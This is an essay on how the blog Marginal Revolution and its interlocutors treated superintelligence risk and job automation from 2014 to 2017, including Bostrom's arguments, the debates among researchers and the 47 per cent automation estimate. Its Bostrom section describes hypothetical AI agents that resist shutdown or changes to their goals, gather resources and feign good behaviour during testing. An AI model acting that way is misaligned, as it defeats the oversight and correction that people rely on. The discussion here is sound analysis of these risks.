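# Marginal Revolution on AI risk and automation, 2014 to 2017

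## What was Marginal Revolution, and which warnings about AI did it face?

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University in Virginia, have written since August 2003. Between 2014 and 2017, their many topics included two public worries about artificial intelligence. One was that a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, might wipe out humanity. This worry became familiar in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and some of the best-known people in science and technology spoke publicly about the same subject. The other worry was about automation, the replacement of human labour in a task by machines or software. It was already familiar to newspaper readers from a 2013 Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

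### The blog and its authors

Tabarrok published the blog's first post on 21 August 2003, and Cowen joined two days later. In *Celebrating Marginal Revolution's 20th Anniversary* (2023), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, Cowen recalled hoping for about 5,000 readers, most of them academics. The audience grew far beyond that. Tabarrok remembered that after about five years prominent economists began sending in their papers and asking for a mention, and that the US Treasury invited bloggers in to talk during the financial crisis. Another guest on the episode, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had started reading the blog as a teenager between 2010 and 2012. He described it as part of a network of sites about Bitcoin, libertarianism, rationalism and effective altruism. Much of the early concern about superintelligence came from the rationalist and effective altruist movements,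 so some of the blog's readers had probably encountered the argument before Cowen or Tabarrok wrote about it.

By its own account, Marginal Revolution reflects "the quirks of its authors", and these affect how well a post shows what its writer believed. The blog has averaged four or five posts a day for most of its history. Cowen writes most of them, and Tabarrok's are usually longer. Tabarrok's rule of thumb, which he gave on Conversations with Tyler, is that a post with five explanations for one phenomenon is Cowen's and a post with one explanation is his own. Cowen said that he assumes the reader knows everything and that he likes to mix optimism and pessimism in one post, because people tend to pick a mood first and fit their opinions to it. He also has an alter ego, "Tyrone", who argues for positions Cowen rejects. A list of considerations in a Cowen post is therefore weaker evidence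 of what he believes than a flat assertion by Tabarrok is of what Tabarrok believes.

Many of the posts are comments of a paragraph or two. Some are excerpts from Cowen's newspaper columns, with a link to the rest. A few are guest posts, such as one on AI risk by the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, and these do not state the hosts' own view. Others are lists of links. Cowen (2010), in *Assorted links*, listed nine items, almost all without comment, including a purple octopus, an update on a study of bias among basketball referees and a new critique of fiscal stimulus.

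A link of this kind means that Cowen thought the item worth reading, not that he agreed with it. He sometimes said so explicitly, as when he recommended a post on interest rates in another Marginal Revolution list "though I am not sure I agree with it". The blog's early link to Bitcoin is an even clearer case. Cowen said in 2023 that someone had sent it to him and that he posted it because it was a new idea, though he did not understand it even superficially. A "hat tip", or a "via" followed by a name, credits whoever pointed out the item and does not imply that anyone agrees with its contents.

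Cowen also wrote columns throughout the period. He wrote for *The New York Times* until 2016, and on 18 July of that year Bloomberg (2016) announced that he had joined its commentary arm, Bloomberg View, as a staff columnist. Cowen later said he had written for the Times for about ten years and for Bloomberg for about eight, so he started at the Times around 2006. The columns are often a better guide to his reasoning than the blog, since he wrote them for people who did not already follow him.

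Cowen had also already published two popular books relevant to the subject. *The Great Stagnation* (2011) argued that growth in American living standards had slowed since the early 1970s because the country had used up the "low-hanging fruit" of free land, the big inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the gains from educating bright people who had previously gone without schooling. In the hopeful last chapter, which he has complained that nobody mentions, Cowen expected the internet to bring new breakthroughs. In *Average Is Over* (2013), he assumed that machine intelligence would advance and considered who would gain. He predicted that the winners would be a minority, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of Americans, whose skills complement those of intelligent machines, while most other people would face flat or falling wages. His model was "freestyle" chess, in which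 a person and a program play as a team and the person's skill lies in knowing when to trust the program. So before the alarm of 2014, Cowen already regarded slow technical progress as a serious problem, and already worried that intelligent machines would increase inequality.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, worried instead about existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. His earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set a high bar for superintelligence. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, falls short because it is good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community also fall short, because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

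The argument begins with a machine that matches human beings in general ability. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, cited a survey in which the median view among AI experts was a 50 per cent chance of such a machine by mid-century. He put little weight on the date and thought the machine could come much sooner or much later.

A machine at that level can do the work of an AI researcher, including work on improving itself. *Superintelligence* models the rate at which a system's intelligence then rises as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). While human engineers supply the effort, it grows slowly. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of the effort, which then grows with the system's own intelligence. Intelligence grows exponentially if difficulty stays constant,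 but only linearly if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends a good deal on how hard the later improvements are. Bostrom thought a slow transition possible but took a fast one seriously, and he argued that a single project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to impose its goals on the world.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which a system can use for any purpose, including counting grains of sand. He argued that a highly intelligent system might still not see that counting sand is pointless or that killing people is wrong. Even if moral truths exist, and fully grasping them would move any rational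 agent to act on them, a system could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a sand-counter is likely, though Bostrom did think simple goals would be easier to build in than human values.

The next step, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains why strange goals are dangerous. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An agent with a goal that extends into the future has reason to stay in existence, so that it can do more to achieve the goal, and to stop anyone from changing the goal. It also has reason to become more intelligent and to acquire better technology and more resources. A modest goal does not obviously prevent this. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources after making them, to check and recheck the count, as long as checking doesn't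 interfere with anything else it cares about.

Such an agent would have reason to get rid of humans, because they might switch it off and because it could use the atoms they are made of. Bostrom concluded that most final goals would lead to human destruction if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. The builders of the first superintelligence must therefore get its goal right beforehand. Good behaviour during testing would not prove that the goal was right, because an agent with a bad goal has reason to cooperate for as long as cooperation serves that goal. Bostrom responded to the idea of switching the agent off by asking whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck.

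The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious, to hate anyone, or to want to live in the way that animals do. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" for convergent aims because it suggests feeling; people file tax returns without any drive to do so, because filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other plans. His earlier paper mentions the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect only with the proviso "if it has one". The objection that machines will never feel or desire anything therefore doesn't answer the argument, unless the objector can also show that planning ability depends on feeling.

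*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review of the book, collected three better objections. The economist Robin Hanson, a colleague of Cowen and Tabarrok at George Mason, argued that "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental modules, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress, which counts against a sharp jump at the crossover point. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suggested that growing complexity might limit intelligence, which could also explain why whales and elephants are not cleverer than people despite their bigger brains.

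All three objections concern the speed and concentration of progress. If they hold, people would have longer to notice and correct a badly chosen goal, and no single machine could dominate, but they don't show that an intelligent machine would have acceptable goals. Bostrom himself conceded that competition complicates his case, since an agent with equally powerful rivals may not find it worthwhile to grab resources. An economist might well challenge him most on this point. Many newspaper critics made the easier argument that existing AI is limited. As Brundage noted, that misses a key point of the book, which is that highly intelligent machines may well be decades away, but keeping them safe is hard enough to justify serious research now.

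### The public warnings

Most people who heard about the danger in these years heard a much shorter version of it from celebrities. The first was Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist. On 1 May 2014, while the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article put the two worries on one timeline: autonomous weapons in the near term, great wealth and great economic dislocation in the medium term, and further ahead machines that nobody might be able to control. The four pointed out that no physical law prevents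 matter from computing better than a brain does. They compared the world's response to hearing from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and replying that we will leave the lights on.

Hawking made his more famous remark in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, in reply to a question about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In a longer quotation published by Rappler, a Philippine news site, he also acknowledged that the primitive forms already in use had proved very useful. He was concerned that full AI would take off on its own and redesign itself.

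Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October, an audience member asked him about AI at a symposium for the centenary of the aerospace department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site, reported his guess that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and his comparison of it to "summoning the demon", which got wide press coverage. He added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. By Brundage's account, $1.5 million of that was to go to a centre under Bostrom's leadership.

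Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was the mildest of the three. Answering questions from users of the website Reddit on 28 January 2015, he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines first to do many jobs without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and to become a concern a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. (His proposal to tax robots came two years afterwards and had to do with jobs.)

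On 15 July 2017, Musk took his warning about AI to the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. He told the governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and a rare case in which government should regulate before harm occurred, because by the time it reacted it would be too late. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, asked what rules he had in mind beyond telling companies to slow down. Musk proposed starting with an agency that would first find out what AI developers were doing, then write the rules once it understood.

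## What did the blog publish on the danger of superintelligent AI?

Marginal Revolution's main post on superintelligence between 2014 and 2017 was a guest post by Ramez Naam in May 2015. Neither Cowen nor Tabarrok appears to have written his own post or column in those years on Bostrom's argument or on the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates, but that is not evidence of what either thought.

Cowen's closest post to this subject, *Do I think Robin Hanson’s “Age of Em” actually will happen?* (2016), is about a different forecast. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* described a future civilisation dominated by "ems", working copies of human minds made by scanning brains and run on computers. Cowen liked the book, but his answer to the question was no. He called his reasons "a sort of punting", because he thought deference was very often right outside one's own expertise. The neuroscientists he knew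 had never mentioned such a future to him. The people who predicted it claimed expertise in several neighbouring fields, but he thought this was no sign that they were right unless they could persuade the specialists. He also argued that if an em economy were coming reasonably soon, it should already affect the price of things such as 100-year bonds, and he could find no trace of it in market prices.

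Hanson retorted that Cowen had spent too much time around media pundits if he expected to hear a buzz about big changes a century or more away. In the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader asked whether Cowen had said much about superintelligence. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that Cowen had not, as far as they knew.

Cowen's post gives his method for forecasts outside economics, which was to defer to the specialists and look at prices. Naam had made the same appeal to specialists a year earlier. Cowen's post has no direct bearing on Bostrom's argument, since someone could reject ems and still fear an AI that engineers built from scratch.

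### Naam's guest post

Naam had worked at Microsoft and managed AI researchers, but said he was not one himself. He began Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* by saying that, as far as he knew, Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers either. He then quoted four AI researchers and added his own argument.

Naam's opening made the warnings look more like the work of outsiders than they were. Hawking's article of May 2014 had Stuart Russell, one of the field's best-known researchers, as a co-author. It is reasonable to ask what specialists think, but their expertise may not cover the whole question. Someone who builds speech recognition systems knows a great deal about how well they work and what they are likely to do next. Whether a far more capable planner would have reason to resist being switched off is partly a question about rational choice, which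 experience with speech recognition doesn't settle. So the four quotations need to be judged on their content as well as their sources.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He said this fear assumes that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. Of the four, this comes closest to answering Bostrom, but only half of it does. Bostrom's sand-counting machine gets its final goal from people, perhaps by mistake, so free will is not involved.

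The other half of Etzioni's point is stronger. A program can predict the weather very well without trying to bring anything about, and Bostrom's argument is about agents that pursue a goal over time. If developers built only predictors, much of the danger he described would go away. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what developers choose to build, and they have an obvious commercial reason to build systems that carry out tasks instead of just giving advice.

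Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried about near-term problems with AI, such as trading algorithms that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations and cut off large areas. He dismissed "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" as unrealistic, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a machine waking up. Littman's examples slightly support Bostrom, since a power grid can do a lot of harm by doing what its designers specified in a situation they didn't foresee.

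Some people ask what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards. Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, responded that most of them are not AI researchers or even computer scientists, which does not answer the question. Bostrom's account offers an answer of sorts, which is that an agent with a truly benevolent goal would have reason to keep it. Bostrom was more worried about an agent whose goal was wrong from the start.

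Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that computers were becoming more intelligent in useful ways, but that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to "sentience and consciousness". Bostrom doesn't claim that it is, so Ng's remark doesn't answer him. Bostrom's argument even relies on Ng's distinction between intelligence and sentience.

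Naam himself argued that companies have little incentive to build conscious appliances. He asked whether anyone would want a self-driving car with opinions, which might ask for a raise or refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods, when they could have one with no sentience that was extremely good at navigating and following instructions. He said the same of search engines and toasters. The argument is fairly convincing, but a car that is very good at finding means to an end somebody else has set is a much less capable version of the kind of machine Bostrom was worried about.

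On a more charitable reading, which leaves out the word "sentience", Naam may have meant that buyers will reject disobedient machines, so competition between manufacturers will produce obedient ones. That would address Bostrom's argument, and it probably works for cars, whose disobedience would be easy to notice. It works less well for a system capable enough to behave well during testing, since buyers can only reject the disobedience they see.

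A few months later, Hawking drew the distinction himself in answers to Reddit users, as summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015). He said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of people in charge of a hydroelectric project, who would flood an anthill without hating ants.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large following among rationalists, answered within days in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that Naam had quoted the same "cherry-picked" researchers as every other article of the kind and had then stopped, without asking whether others disagreed. (He also called him "Ramez Naam of Marginal Revolution", which makes a guest sound like one of the hosts.)

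Alexander limited his counter-list to professors with many highly cited papers, or respected scientists in industry, who worked on AI and had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity (roughly, runaway machine progress) or extreme risk. He found ten living researchers and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had both expected machines to surpass people. Russell, first on the list, had answered those who saw no conceivable risk for centuries by pointing out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The list also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, who warned that "superintelligent slaves" would become superintelligent adversaries.

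The list shows that the worry wasn't confined to outsiders. It doesn't show how common the worry was, because Alexander chose his names for their views, as Naam had. A researcher could also qualify by expecting superintelligence soon, without expecting it to go badly. Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon University, foresaw the end of human domination and welcomed it, because he regarded robots as humanity's heirs. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, called self-improving machines "incredibly dangerous" but thought early general AI would be safe and a good test bed for making later systems friendly.

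Alexander thought that competing lists gave the wrong impression. By his account, both camps accepted that human-level AI was nowhere near, that banning research would be foolish, and that a few bright people should start on the preliminary work. His best example was LeCun, who said when asked to clarify his views that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions, though there was quite a bit of time. Naam's post did not convey this. Alexander thought the camps mostly disagreed about whether people could deal with the problem when they came to it or whether a very fast takeoff would leave them no time.

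He was harsher on Etzioni's point. He wrote that anyone who had read Bostrom knew that computers not creating their own goals "is exactly the problem". He is right about where the goals come from, but he doesn't address the stronger part of Etzioni's objection, that an intelligent system may have no goals to pursue.

One of Alexander's readers, Harald K, objected to relying on the opinions of AI researchers. He argued that people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to make it their career, so one would expect some AI researchers to believe in superintelligence, just as a surprising number of astrophysicists believe that Mars has, or once had, microbial life. Alexander replied that he could accept this as long as the same people didn't also dismiss non-researchers as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader, Steve Johnson, saw no inconsistency in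 dismissing both groups, since they can be unreliable for different reasons. Johnson is logically correct, but someone who rejects both groups can no longer do what Naam did and cite expert opinion as a reason for calm.

### What larger samples of researchers said

A survey shows what researchers think better than either list does, and one already existed when Naam wrote. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had collected answers from 170 people, some of them recruited at conferences on general AI, where believers are probably over-represented. As Alexander reported, the respondents on average gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. They also gave about a one-in-three chance that such machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published five months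 before Naam's post, reported that the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected human-level machines this century but thought it very hard to say when.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a less self-selected group, researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences the year before. They asked the researchers to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. Among the 352 who took part, the median probability was 5 per cent for an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and 20 per cent for an extremely good one.

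The team also showed part of the sample a version of Russell's argument about machines with badly specified goals. About 70 per cent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but about 63 per cent thought working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. This fits Alexander's description quite well, since the typical researcher neither dismissed the problem nor felt much urgency about it.

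A much larger survey by Grace's group in late 2023 had 2,778 respondents. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent, even after the release of ChatGPT. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The exact figures deserve some caution because only about a fifth of those contacted replied in 2016, and a smaller share in 2023. Skill at machine learning also doesn't make someone good at forecasting what society will do with it. Still, the best available answer to Naam's question about what AI researchers think of the risk is that most expect things to go well and many see a small but real chance of disaster.

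### Sumner and Caplan

In March 2017, the monetary economist Scott Sumner argued on the economics site Econlib that the division among experts on AI risk was itself a reason for laypeople to worry. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the worried experts are right, and those experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent. The reader should then put it at 3 per cent or more, even if the other experts are certain that there is no risk. To get the figure close to zero, the reader needs a reason to give the worried experts almost no weight, which is hard for an outsider to have.

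The argument has a limit, because if a warning from any group of credentialed people were enough to establish a serious risk, a layperson would have to worry about a great many things. Sumner's version is more plausible than most because the people who disagreed included leading figures in the relevant field. Naam took the calm of some researchers as a reason for others to be calm, whereas Sumner would have needed something close to agreement among experts.

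Sumner ends his post with a hat tip to Cowen, which suggests that Cowen had pointed him to something on the subject but doesn't show that Cowen agreed with him.

Sumner was responding to Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Cowen and Tabarrok at George Mason, who had told the news site Vox that AI is "no more scary than the human beings behind it". Caplan argued that people design AI to serve its creators, much as they breed domesticated animals. He thought North Korean AI would be frightening the way North Korean missiles are, but he called scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid". Sumner wasn't reassured even by the claim that AI is no scarier than the people behind it, because some people are very frightening. He mentioned the Unabomber, who thought the Industrial Revolution was a mistake, and asked readers to imagine someone with AI who regarded humans as a threat to the natural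 environment.

Bostrom would raise a different objection. Caplan assumed that the designers get what they intend, but Bostrom was asking whether they can do so with a system cleverer than they are. Domestication is a poor guide because no breeder has had to control an animal that could plan better than the breeder.

Caplan had held much the same view before *Superintelligence* came out. He wrote on Econlib (2013) about a debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for years. Caplan agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places at once, but was surprised that Hanson found the idea plausible at all. One of his "two obvious reasons to yawn" was that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. That is a fair warning against long chains of speculation, but it can't show that a superintelligence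 would be safe, since nobody can observe one before it exists.

In March 2016 he replied point by point, again on Econlib (2016), to a list of premises from Yudkowsky that included orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility that AI would gain in capability very rapidly. One reader noticed that he had "quickly agreed" to a premise that seemed to make dangerous AI easy to build. Another pressed him on why he thought rapid gains were so unlikely. Among people who accept the first two premises, most of the disagreement is about how fast AI would improve, as it was between Hanson and Bostrom.

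### Cowen's stated views from 2022

Cowen's recorded views on AI catastrophe date from the 2020s, when language models had made the subject hard to avoid, and even then he was slow to take it up. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, complained that he had said the topic "makes my head hurt" but had not engaged with it.

In December 2022, Tyler Cowen spoke about effective altruism at the University of St Andrews. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), he described the movement's worry that AI "may pulp us into paperclips" and wondered how, historically and sociologically, that worry had become linked to its work against malaria.

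Cowen made his fullest argument about AI risk on Marginal Revolution in March 2023. He argued that nobody who lived through the arrival of the printing press could have foreseen its long-run effects, and that people today are equally unable to foresee those of AI. He saw extinction as one distant possibility among many. In his view, halting AI would not restore a safe and stable world, because the unusual calm of recent decades was going to end anyway. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023) records that Alexander objected, the economics writer Noah Smith broadly agreed with Cowen, Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed at great length, and Cowen then replied to Alexander.

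Alexander accused Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference from "nobody can predict what will happen" to "it will probably be fine". If astronomers saw a huge alien starship heading for Earth, he wrote, people wouldn't know what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that there was nothing to worry about. This is a good reply to Cowen's treatment of extinction as just one more distant possibility, but it doesn't address his other point, that slowing down also has unpredictable consequences. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, thought the quarrel was about the burden of proof and called it "null hypothesis football", because the sides disagreed about whether to assume AI is safe or dangerous until someone proves otherwise.

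Cowen was still arguing in May 2023 that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state power over a risk that was far from certain, according to a summary of his appearance on the podcast EconTalk, which he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*. In an interview with the magazine The Point, quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". That presumably includes 2014 to 2017, but he was recalling his views later, so the quotation is weaker evidence than a post from those years.

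Cowen has been much more sceptical about catastrophe than about how useful AI will be. In August 2025 New Savanna (2025) quoted him as expecting future AIs to be "very smart and useful" but to have significant limitations. The blogger was surprised, because he had thought Cowen was more of an enthusiast. Cowen has also signed a statement with Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and hundreds of others. According to the Cato Institute, the signatories accept that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. The dangers they describe are economic, above all the large-scale loss of jobs.

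## Did Cowen expect automation to hurt workers?

Cowen thought automation would be hard on many workers for several decades but leave people far better off in the very long run. He doubted that machines would put most people permanently out of work. The Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk seemed to imply a worse outcome, and many readers took it as a forecast.

### The 47 per cent estimate

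In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) tried to work out which existing American jobs computer-controlled equipment could take over. They believed that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task except handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding and persuading people.

They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates what each occupation demands of a worker. With a group of machine learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in it, assuming plentiful data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose nine O\*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, to measure the three bottlenecks.

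A program called a Gaussian process classifier then learned how the labels varied with the ratings and applied the pattern to all 702 occupations in the study. It gives each occupation a hidden "automatability" score *f* and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of 0 becomes 50 per cent, and a score of about 0.85 becomes 70 per cent. The method assumes, roughly, that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, but it doesn't require the score to rise or fall in a straight line with each rating. For an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones, the probability moves towards 50 per cent.

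Frey and Osborne tested the program 100 times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it guess the labels of the other half. It scored 0.894, where random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect guessing 1. This suggests the labels followed a consistent pattern, but it can't show that they were correct, because the test only compares the program's guesses with the judgements of the people who trained it.

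Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if its probability of automation was at least 0.7. These occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers, while medium-risk occupations employed 19 per cent and low-risk ones 33 per cent. The 47 per cent includes every worker in an occupation rated 0.71 but nobody in one rated 0.69, so it doesn't measure the share of work that machines can do or the expected share of jobs that will disappear.

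The estimate covers jobs that existed in 2010 and leaves out any that automation might create. Frey and Osborne gave the timing only as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction". But the original paper also described high-probability occupations as likely to be automated "relatively soon", which gave readers some reason to treat it as one. By 2018, according to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England had adopted the method, and an architect of Finland's basic income trial had cited the study.

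### Lower estimates and a test

In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, Robin Hanson (2015), an early critic, called the 47 per cent a "made-up figure" because it came mainly from subjective labels that Frey and Osborne had hardly explained.

Researchers at the University of Mannheim objected instead that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They used a survey of individual workers' tasks and concluded that only 9 per cent of jobs were at risk. The OECD later estimated the figure at 14 per cent across its member countries.

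Osborne and Frey replied that the Mannheim model also took account of sex, education and income, so it would rate a female taxi driver with a PhD as less likely to be replaced by self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to explain a gap between 14 and 47 per cent. They have a good case on both points. In *Behind the headline number*, even Coelli and Borland (2019), two of their sternest critics, thought the Mannheim figure was low mostly because the survey sorted workers into just 39 broad occupational groups. The 9 per cent figure should therefore not be treated as a correction of the 47 per cent figure.

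Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, also criticised the Oxford estimate. The labellers had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, though the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing. They had also assumed that the necessary data would be available, although gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Raising the cut-off for high risk from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the share of workers in that category from 64 per cent to 31 per cent. The estimate also rated occupations that demand more manual dexterity as more automatable, even though Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as a barrier.

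Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. They tested only whether the probabilities helped explain which occupations grew faster. Taken alone, they did. A probability of 1 rather than 0 was associated with about 6.6 percentage points less growth. After they accounted for whether an occupation was routine and whether it was manual or mental, the difference shrank to 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7 per cent overall, and the number of personal care aides, supposedly at high risk, nearly doubled. Five years is a short period for testing a claim about a decade or two, but the older idea that computers replace routine work did at least as well as the more elaborate new method.

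Studies of what automation has already done are better evidence of harm to workers. *Robots and jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) looked at industrial robots in American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo also pointed out that a job a machine could do is safe if the machine costs too much, and that higher productivity may create other jobs.

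Marginal Revolution's *Beware the mediocre robots* (2019) praised a later paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo as one of the most important new pieces on the subject. Its lesson was that the "mediocre robot is the true jobs killer". A very productive machine makes people richer, and they spend some of the extra money on things other workers produce, but an automated phone system replaces the receptionist without making anyone much richer. The two economists thought this had been happening since the 1990s, especially since 2000, with a net fall in demand for labour.

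### Cowen's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Cowen worried about how long workers would have to wait for the benefits of automation. He had explained this by August 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky asked him why automation should cause unemployment now if the Industrial Revolution had gone fine. Cowen challenged the premise in his answer, which Mother Jones quoted in *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution*. He said the machines got going in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw no big wage gains until the 1840s. He added that welfare benefits and the cost of complying with employment rules were much greater now, so the damage was more likely to be people leaving the labour force.

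He repeated the history in an interview with Australian Radio National, which he excerpted in February 2014 in Marginal Revolution's *Tyler Cowen on the adjustment to growing automation*. He expected this time to be a lot like the last, with "a transition period of many decades" that would be tough for many people, but he expected the very long run to be "splendid".

Two months later, in a New York Times column that the Mercatus Center republished as *Automation Alone Isn’t Killing Jobs*, Cowen gave reasons why the adjustment might be harder this time. He began by arguing against panic, saying that human wants are unlimited, so there is always more work to do, and that American unemployment was only 4 per cent in 2000, after two centuries of machinery. He also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that even people who are worse at everything can gain by selling their services,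 because hiring them frees more skilled people for more productive work.

Cowen worried that workers could no longer move to new jobs so easily. For much of the twentieth century, a man leaving the farm could get a factory job with a high school diploma and a willingness to work, at least if he was white. Many of the new jobs were in health care and education, which require specialised training. Others, such as greeting customers or looking after the elderly, were a poor fit for some restless young men. Almost a third of workers needed a licence to do their jobs. The growing industries also hired fewer people for a given amount of growth. Cowen didn't blame machines alone, and thought the financial crisis had sped up a process that would otherwise have been much slower.

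Frey and Osborne's history of technology supports Cowen's view on skills. Nineteenth-century machines often replaced skilled craftsmen with larger numbers of unskilled workers. In one craft shop, two men spent 118 hours of labour making a plough. In a mechanised factory, 52 workers performing 97 separate tasks made one with less than four hours of labour in total.

Cowen made his fullest historical case for concern about automation in a February 2017 Bloomberg column, which The Japan Times also ran. When he raised his concerns, people usually asked why this time should be different. He replied that it probably wouldn't be, "and that's exactly why we should be concerned".

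He wrote that private consumption per head in Britain rose by only about 22 per cent from 1760 to 1831, or about 0.28 per cent a year. At that rate, living standards take about 250 years to double. He cited estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark that English real wages may have fallen by about 10 per cent between 1770 and 1810, and that workers waited 60 to 70 years after industrialisation began for sustained gains. Average consumption can rise while wages fall because it includes what landowners and manufacturers consume.

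Historians disagree about these wages. The estimates that Frey and Osborne collected range from a near-doubling of real wages between 1820 and 1850 to an improvement of less than 15 per cent in working-class living standards over the century from 1770. Even in the optimistic estimate, the big gains came six decades after 1760, so Cowen's claim about the delay is better supported than any particular wage figure.

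He thought the United States might be on a similar track. Median household income had fallen since 1999, and by some accounts the median man had earned more in 1969. He acknowledged that economists disputed the gloomier figures, but he saw the fact that the data could produce them at all as a sign that transition costs, the losses people bear while an economy adjusts, were higher than many economists liked to think.

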